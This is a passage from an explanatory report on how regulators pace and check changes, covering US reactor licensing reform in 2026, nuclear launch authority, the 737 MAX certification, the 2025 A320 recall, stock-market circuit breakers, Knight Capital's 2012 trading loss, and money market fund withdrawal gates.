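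### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 rules

Since 2025, the US government has tried to speed up nuclear licensing by limiting how long reviews may take, which is the opposite of a waiting period. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations. The order gives the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. It also calls for deadlines on licence amendments, and enforces all these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover from applicants.

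The order led to a proposal on 1 July 2026, which Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes as a 553-page document with 17 measures. The public had 45 days to comment, so anyone who wanted to read the whole document in that time had to read about twelve pages a day.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains the proposal's two changes to 10 CFR 50.59. The first would let operators show numerically that an increase in risk is minimal. Most US plants have a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. Operators could use this model for the first two criteria, which cover the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. They would still have to preserve safety margins and backup protections, and could use only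 models that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application.

NRC staff presented the proposed thresholds to the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on 8 July, according to *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026). A single change would be allowed to raise the chance of core damage by up to 5 in 10 million a year, or one additional accident in two million years of operation. The limit on the increase in the chance of a large early release of radioactivity would be a tenth of that. After the change, the plant's total risk of core damage would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

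These rules limit the size of each change and the total risk, but not how fast an operator can approach the limit on the total. A reactor with a core-damage risk of 1 in 20,000 a year could make a hundred changes of the maximum size before reaching that limit. At five a year, the average number of evaluations in 2014, that would take twenty years. It would actually take longer, because most changes would add less than the maximum and some would reduce the risk.

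The second change is to the eighth criterion, which covers methods of calculation. At present, an operator usually needs an amendment to use a new method unless the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the operator's programme for testing a method and measuring its uncertainties. The operator could then adopt new versions through that programme without further approval.

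This criterion was also at issue at San Onofre, where NRC inspectors questioned after the leak whether Edison had departed from its approved methods. They dropped the matter because the agency had approved the new method at other plants for "similar" applications, although the regulation refers to the "intended" application. The proposal would allow more such changes but require more evidence that the operator had tested the method properly.

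The NRC argues that the existing rule can discourage safety improvements. For example, an operator may need an amendment to use a modern computer model simply because it differs from the original, even if it predicts the plant's behaviour more accurately. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement from the NRC (2026) that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

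Bob Martin, a member of the advisory committee, was less sure about the timing. He recalled that changing a safety code used to take several people a year or more and involved rerunning all the analyses. This was painful, he said, but people trusted the result because they knew what was in the code. He worried that programs written with AI accumulate leftover branches that nobody fully understands, and that the risk data behind the proposal come from a time when people wrote the code. Kevin Heller, one of the NRC staff presenting the change, agreed that such programs deserve extra caution but pointed out that people still write many methods by hand. Another member, Craig Harrington, noted that the NRC could address the problem when it approved each operator's testing programme.

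The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, took a middle position on the July package. McGuire urged the NRC in the group's public comment to keep protections for health and the environment while making its work more efficient.

In July, Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, which would miss the order's 23 November 2026 deadline for final rules. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. It lets applicants rely on tests and analyses from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. The NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial project's safety independently. Opponents, including the anti-nuclear group NIRS (2026), had objected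 that the draft would speed up licensing by changing the safety standard.

The NRC has also been changing how outsiders check its decisions. A rule that took effect on 15 May gives it more flexibility in running the hearings the law requires for some licences. In November it announced a rule focusing the advisory committee on safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the rule is partly meant to help the agency meet the order's timelines. The committee's chairman supported the change. The rule lets a small group of experts spend more time on unfamiliar designs, but makes them less likely to notice a problem in a familiar one.

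Inspections matter more when operators can make more changes without approval. The NRC adopted a new oversight process on 30 March 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the process will probably reduce the hours spent on routine inspections. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes revisions that cut safety inspection resources by about 38 percent and security inspection resources by half. If the NRC also examines fewer of the changes that operators make without approval under 10 CFR 50.59, it will be less likely to catch a change that needed approval.

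### Nuclear weapons

The US armed forces also have procedures for controlling nuclear weapons, but most of these are meant to stop anyone from using a weapon without an order. They do little to slow an order from the president.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each must know enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because many of the weapons were at allied bases where foreign troops might have seized them.

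The U.S. president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. He may consult the secretary of defense, military commanders or Congress, but he needs nobody's consent. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic. They must refuse an illegal order, but they have no general power to reject a lawful order they consider unwise.

The president may have very little time to order a nuclear launch. The United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can target. *Launch under attack* means firing them after sensors have detected incoming missiles but before those missiles land. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive. Suppose officers need eight minutes to detect the attack, assess it and reach the president, and another ten to transmit the order and launch the missiles. The president would then have twelve minutes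 to decide. If the attack came from a nearby submarine and took fifteen minutes, he would have no time to decide, because the other steps alone take eighteen.

The main argument for giving leaders more time to decide is that warnings can be false. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the warning within minutes. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in Russia that reached President Yeltsin. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so leaders have to discover that a warning is false before then, and waiting a little longer may let them do so.

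The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, has long urged governments to give leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Supporters of this view add that the United States would lose little by waiting for proof of an attack, because its submarines at sea would survive a strike on the silos and could retaliate hours or days later.

Defenders of launch under attack reply that deterrence depends on what an enemy expects. An enemy who was certain that the president would wait could hope to destroy the missiles in their silos, and might be more tempted to strike first. Taking missiles off alert would allow more time for the decision, but in a crisis each country might rush to make its missiles ready again, and whichever finished first would have an advantage.

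The first argument is weaker than it looks, because an enemy who destroyed every silo would still face the submarines. The second is a good objection to taking missiles off alert, but a president could avoid it by leaving them ready and privately deciding not to fire on warning alone. The enemy could not be sure of this decision, so some deterrence would remain. In 2013, the Obama administration told the Defense Department to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

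The case for delay is stronger when the president is considering a first strike, since there may be no incoming missiles. In 2017, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill that would have barred a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Congress did not pass the bill. One objection to such a rule is that some American allies count on the threat of nuclear first use to deter a conventional invasion, and an enemy might take that threat less seriously if Congress had to vote.

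## How does aviation control changes to aircraft?

Airlines fly thousands of aircraft built to the same design, so one bad change can endanger all of them. Regulators therefore approve the design before aircraft built to it can carry passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues this approval as a *type certificate*. To get one, a manufacturer must show that the design complies with the airworthiness standards for that kind of aircraft (FAA, 1997).

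### Minor, major and significant changes

A manufacturer also needs approval to alter a certified design. The proof required depends on the class of change, under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

| Class | Test | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness | Use an approval method the FAA accepts; the data can follow later |
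| Major | Any other change | Send the FAA data showing that the change, and the areas it affects, comply with the standards |
| Significant | The FAA judges the change significant in light of earlier ones | Meet the latest standards, with some exceptions |
| New type certificate | So extensive that the FAA needs a substantially complete investigation | Apply again, as for a new design |

Whether a change is significant matters because regulators tighten the standards over time, and a manufacturer may follow an older version if the change is not significant. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. Even then, older standards can apply to parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety.

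The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* introduced this test in 2000, when manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly modifying old ones. The FAA recalled in a 2013 notice of the same title that small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original product. For this reason, the FAA now considers each change together with the earlier ones.

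None of these classes has a waiting period, but an application to change an airliner expires after five years. If the FAA hasn't approved the change by then, the manufacturer must reapply or choose a later application date, and meet the standards in force on the new date.

### Letting manufacturers check their own work

The FAA has far too few engineers to check every drawing and test result, so US law lets it delegate some of the checking to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, these people are company employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

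The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, examined the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five families of Boeing aircraft.

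Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and JATR did not consider delegation unsafe in itself. Delegation gives regulators access to specialists they could not otherwise employ, but these specialists depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

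### The 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth aircraft derived from it. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017 as an amendment to the 737's existing type certificate.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

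Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, they found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so they extended MCAS to those conditions. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. JATR found that Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's expanded role.

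Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA's definition of a change also left a gap in the review. Boeing had to examine a change and whatever it affected. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A faulty sensor could activate MCAS, but the review excluded the sensors because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. JATR recommended that manufacturers also examine whatever could affect a change.

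Boeing assumed that a pilot would need four seconds to recognise and counter a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would have moved only about one degree in that time. JATR found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second assumption. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that the four delegated employees who knew of this result told the FAA, though Boeing was not obliged to disclose it.

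Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators found that false sensor readings had triggered MCAS more than twenty times on the first flight and four times on the second.

Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS look like a small change. It was competing with a new version of the Airbus A320 and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead, and one of the people who checked designs for the FAA agreed. Managers also kept a clock in their conference room that counted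 down to the aircraft's first flight.

The two inquiries differ in how much they blame Boeing and the FAA. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, accuses Boeing of concealment and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. JATR concluded that both had followed the rules in treating the MAX as a changed product, but that the rules did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes or how pilots would cope with them. These findings fit together, because a company can more easily play down a change under rules that cover changes one by one.

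More time alone would probably not have prevented the MAX crashes. Certification took almost five years, but the FAA received the safety assessment too late to influence the design of MCAS. The agency had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It made that judgment in hindsight, after two crashes, as did the official who thought the NRC would have rejected the San Onofre generators. Still, the FAA's engineers had little chance to object to a version of MCAS that nobody had described to them.

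### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the review of a critical design feature. The act also gives the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees do delegated work, and makes it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with them.

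These measures give reviewers more information and more freedom to act, but they don't set a minimum review time. Congress also told the FAA to work with other countries to revise the rule for changed products, so that manufacturers assess how a change affects the whole aircraft.

Another provision set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could no longer certify an airliner without a modern system for helping pilots prioritise warnings. The MAX had no such system because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one would be impractical and expensive. When the deadline arrived in December 2022, two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

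The FAA has also used a true rate limit. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the agency capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month because of problems with assembly quality rather than design. It did not raise the cap until October 2025.

### Airworthiness directives and the 2025 A320 recall

Some faults appear only after an aircraft enters service. A regulator can then issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft with the problem. Airlines may not fly an affected aircraft unless they comply.

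The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments. The final version takes effect at least thirty days after it is published. US law allows an agency to skip both the comments and the waiting period if it has "good cause". In an emergency, the FAA sends the directive straight to aircraft owners, and it binds them as soon as they receive it.

Regulators used this procedure after an incident on 30 October 2025. A JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's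 preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

Airbus suspected the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the hinged surfaces that make an aircraft pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, said a software update had introduced the weakness.

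EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) came out the same day and took effect at the end of the next day. Airlines had to install an earlier version of the computer before an affected aircraft's next flight, though they could first fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the software fix essentially reversed the recent update and took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus (2025) counted about 6,000 aircraft as potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed work.

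The American version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need modification. The FAA estimated that modifying each one would take three hours of labour, costing $255, plus parts. The estimate also excludes the cost of disruption. The Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December, according to Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall*. The public could comment on the directive until 19 February 2026, almost twelve weeks after it first took effect.

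EASA later replaced its emergency order through its ordinary process. It published a draft on 16 April 2026, took comments for two weeks, and issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) on 8 July, to take effect on 22 July. The new directive kept the original requirements but clarified which computers they covered and let airlines install other suitable versions. The process took 97 days from draft to effect, compared with about one day for the emergency directive. The slower process added little risk because the emergency order remained in force throughout.

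### Quick to ground, slow to approve

Regulators can take an aircraft out of service much faster than they can approve one. The FAA took nearly five years to certify the 737 MAX but grounded it three days after the second crash. Reverting the A320 software took a weekend.

This difference is reasonable because the two decisions need different amounts of evidence. Airbus recalled the A320s over what a Reuters report carried by Aaj News calls a "possible but unproven link" between the software and the incident. If Airbus was wrong, airlines would lose some flights and a few hours of work on each aircraft, whereas hundreds of people may die if a regulator wrongly approves a new flight-control system. A parked aircraft also has almost no state hazard, although some passengers may drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

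Reverting is this fast only if there is a safe version to go back to. Airlines had already flown with the earlier A320 software. Boeing could not simply remove MCAS, because it had added MCAS to meet the FAA's handling standards. The MAX therefore stayed on the ground for twenty months while Boeing redesigned the software and regulators reviewed it.

Regulators also have to recognise a danger before they can act on it. Airlines flew A320s with the suspect software for the four weeks between the JetBlue incident and the directive. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash, but it gave pilots a procedure to follow and left the MAX flying. A second MAX crashed four months later.

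### Does slow change explain aviation's safety record?

Airline travel is very safe. In the five years before JATR's 2019 review, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. Christopher Hart, who chaired JATR, credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in this record. But a later passage in the same document calls the record "a direct result of human capabilities", and neither passage gives data to distinguish the two explanations.

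The flight before the Lion Air crash, on 28 October 2018, shows how much can depend on the people in the cockpit. The same aircraft had the same faulty sensor, and MCAS forced its nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely. The captain afterwards reported several warnings but not the stabilizer's movements or how the crew had stopped them, so the next day's pilots lacked information that could have helped them.

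Aircraft safety also depends on redundancy. The BEA's notice suggests that the JetBlue aircraft pitched down as control passed from one flight-control computer to another, and that the autopilot then corrected the pitch. MCAS relied on a single sensor, whose failure could trigger it. Training, backup systems and incident reporting would make flying safer even if regulators approved changes twice as fast.

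Slow approval also does not reliably catch faults. The MAX passed a certification that lasted almost five years, and the A320 update reached thousands of aircraft before anyone detected its weakness. Some accidents are unrelated to design changes, such as the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

Slow change could still help indirectly. When a manufacturer keeps most of a design for decades, pilots and mechanics learn its faults, and regulators can correct them across the whole fleet. But a costly review of new designs also encourages manufacturers to keep modifying old ones. Boeing kept the MAX similar enough to earlier 737s to avoid needing a new type certificate, and some of the MAX's basic architecture dated from the 1960s.

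To measure the effect of slow approval, researchers would need to compare airlines with similar training, equipment and reporting but different certification speeds. That is difficult because the main regulators coordinate their rules and airlines everywhere fly the same few types of aircraft. Aviation's record therefore supports the whole combination of safeguards and gives little reason to think that delay alone would make another technology as safe.

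## Do speed limits in finance calm markets or start a rush?

The effect of delay alone is easier to see in stock exchanges than in aviation, because exchanges stop trading for fixed periods and record every price before and after. Traders can often see a halt coming, though, and may hurry to sell before it starts, a problem that rarely comes up in aircraft design.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

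A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The American version compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading in all US shares for fifteen minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another fifteen, and a fall of 20 percent ends it for the day. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

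US exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that disorder had stopped parts of the market even without planned halts. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes the task force's argument that planned halts are better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

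The 1988 rule stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then declines of about 12 and 19 percent. As the Dow rose, the same point drop became a smaller percentage decline. By 27 October 1997, the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but that was only a 4.54 percent fall. The Dow reached it at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, found that the Dow had fallen at least that far in percentage terms on eleven earlier days since 1945. In 1998, the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

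These thresholds were too wide for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes, leaving the Dow about 9 percent down for the day, and then rebounded almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The market never reached the 10 percent threshold, and trading would have continued even if it had, because the first halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The exchanges responded by adopting the current thresholds and extending the hours in which they apply.

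Regulators also introduced limits for individual shares, since a share can collapse while the index barely moves. Under a system called *limit up-limit down*, a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes (Sidley, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, 2020). For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below that average. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so it limits how fast a price can change but not how far.

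These pauses are normally uncommon. In January 2020 they affected 1.4 percent of the shares listed on the two main US exchanges, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. In March, when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States, they affected more than 28 percent.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on only one day in its first 32 years. In March 2020 it stopped trading on four days within a week and a half, each time at the 7 percent threshold.

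| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts worked. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within fifteen minutes of each halt ending. The process was weakest in the Chicago futures market, where staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later.

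It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed anyone. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from large trading firms, concluded that they probably did. It found that second-to-second price swings shrank after trading resumed, to about the size seen on other turbulent days that spring. On the first three days with halts, more shares hit the upper edge of their price band than the lower one after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also studied the four halts and said in an announcement carried by DerivSource that selling pressure eased on average after trading resumed and prices became more informative.

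Both groups represent the exchanges that run the halts, and neither could observe how prices would have moved on those mornings without a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, usually the most volatile part of the day, so prices might have settled anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The evidence from March 2020 shows more clearly that short halts did no obvious harm than that they helped.

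### Knight Capital and checks before a trade

A market-wide halt takes effect only after prices have fallen. Regulators can also require brokers to check each order before it reaches the market, which matters most when a computer sends orders faster than anyone can read them.

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had written software to take part. The software ran on eight servers and reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.

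Technicians installed the new software a few servers at a time from 27 July. One technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. Installing the software gradually gave little protection because the programme that used the new code had not started yet.

When it did start, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg. This function split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to stop it, without testing the function again, so it kept sending orders.

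In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Its engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg there too. The version they went back to contained the fault, unlike the earlier A320 software.

Less than two years earlier, the SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. People can hardly react much faster than that, so the check has to be automatic and come before the trade.

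The *market access rule* therefore requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order if it

- would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset financial limit;
- has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to duplicate another order; or
- breaks a regulation that applies before an order is entered, or involves a security the customer may not trade.

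The broker must control these checks itself. This requirement ended "naked" access, in which customers used a broker's identity to send orders that the broker never screened. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule does not specify the size of the financial limits, and the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves that to the broker's reasonable business judgement, though the broker should be able to justify its choice.

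According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had many controls in earlier parts of its system but almost none at the last point before orders reached the market. It did not compare the orders leaving its router with those coming in, and its main risk-monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If these built up steadily, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within the first second.

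Knight also had no written procedure for checking new installations or for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

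Like Southern California Edison at San Onofre, Knight had assessed its own compliance and found it satisfactory. Its reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but left its other controls unchanged.

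This kind of check gives nobody a reason to rush, because customers with ordinary orders never notice it and a faulty program sends the same orders with or without a limit. But investors who fear they are about to lose access to their money do have a reason to rush.

### The magnet effect

If traders expect a halt when the market has fallen 7 percent, some may sell at 6 percent while they still can. Their selling pushes the price down further and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

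*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even when nobody panics. In the basic model, set out in an earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. This is reasonably safe while the market is open, because they can keep their debts under control by selling a few shares whenever the price falls.

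The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls a set percentage below where it started. Optimists cannot sell after that, and a further fall could bankrupt them, so they refuse to hold any shares with borrowed money when the market closes. Only pessimists are left to buy the shares they sell, so the price has to fall to what the pessimists think the shares are worth.

Suppose optimists value a share at $100, pessimists value it at $90, and optimists own 80 percent of the wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the price is the average of the two values weighted by wealth, or about $98. When a circuit breaker closes the market, the price must be $90, a drop of about $8. If optimists own only 20 percent of the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker is about $92, so the drop is only about $2. This explains the 2017 paper's surprising result that a circuit breaker disturbs the market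 most when pessimists are few.

Optimists anticipate this, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. As a result, prices are lower on average and become more volatile as the threshold gets closer. A circuit breaker still makes extremely large daily swings less likely, but it makes medium-sized ones more common. Regulators who choose a threshold based on price movements from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the market will hit it.

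Chen and colleagues compared these predictions with trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market approached a threshold. Trading also increased, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. This fits the model, though a market that has just fallen 5 percent is likely to be unusually volatile for other reasons too.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and found none at the 7 or 13 percent thresholds. It noted that on 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back. On the days with a halt, the index kept falling afterwards and stopped at various levels, none near a threshold except perhaps on 16 March. But a magnet effect would change how fast prices approach a threshold, and where they settle after a halt is weak evidence about that. On 16 March the index reached the threshold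 in one second, so there was hardly any approach to study.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. In the basic model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, which happens in the United States only after a fall of 20 percent. Being unable to trade for fifteen minutes is a much smaller risk, so investors have less reason to sell early. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, because the market has never come close to it under the current rules.

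According to Chen and colleagues, circuit breakers can help or harm investors, depending on why people trade. A halt hurts people who trade to share risk, such as an investor who needs to reduce a dangerous position. But if most of the trading is irrational speculation, a halt can leave investors better off overall.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a steep fall in share prices the previous year. Trading would stop for fifteen minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent.

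The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the first halt ended, it fell to the second threshold in seven minutes. On 7 January, it reached both again, and the entire trading session lasted half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule the same day.

The first halt may have worked as a warning. When trading resumed, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to do it immediately. In March 2020, the American market had to fall another 6 points after its first halt to trigger a second, which would have lasted only fifteen minutes.

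In October 1997, the US thresholds amounted to falls of about 4.5 and 7.2 percent, almost the same as China's, and the second also closed the market for the day. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reported that the exchanges widened the thresholds the following year partly because of concern that they "might spark panic selling rather than stemming it".

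Studies of the Chinese episode are mostly critical. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looks at a few shares that rose to their daily price ceiling while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices increased sixfold when the index came within 3 percent of the circuit breaker. Still, China's rule operated for only four trading days, and some of the selling would have happened without it.

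### Withdrawal gates on money market funds

Investors also rush to withdraw their money when they expect limits on withdrawals. A money market fund lends its investors' money for short periods, and the investors expect to be able to withdraw it at any time. *Prime* funds lend mainly to banks and other companies. After a run on these funds in 2008, the SEC wanted to give managers a way to stop the next one.

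From October 2016, a prime fund could restrict withdrawals if less than 30 percent of its total assets were *weekly liquid assets*, meaning assets it could turn into cash within a week. It could charge investors a fee for withdrawing or impose a *gate*, which blocked withdrawals for up to ten business days. Funds had to publish their weekly liquid assets every business day, so investors could see how close a fund was to the 30 percent threshold.

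A fund that has 35 percent of its money in weekly liquid assets, and uses them to pay investors who leave, will reach the 30 percent line after withdrawals of only about 7 percent of the fund. A fund that starts with 45 percent will reach that line after withdrawals of about 21 percent. An investor in the first fund therefore has much more reason to worry about what others are doing and to leave before them.

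Marco Cipriani and three other economists had already shown in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014) that allowing a fund to restrict withdrawals can itself cause a run.

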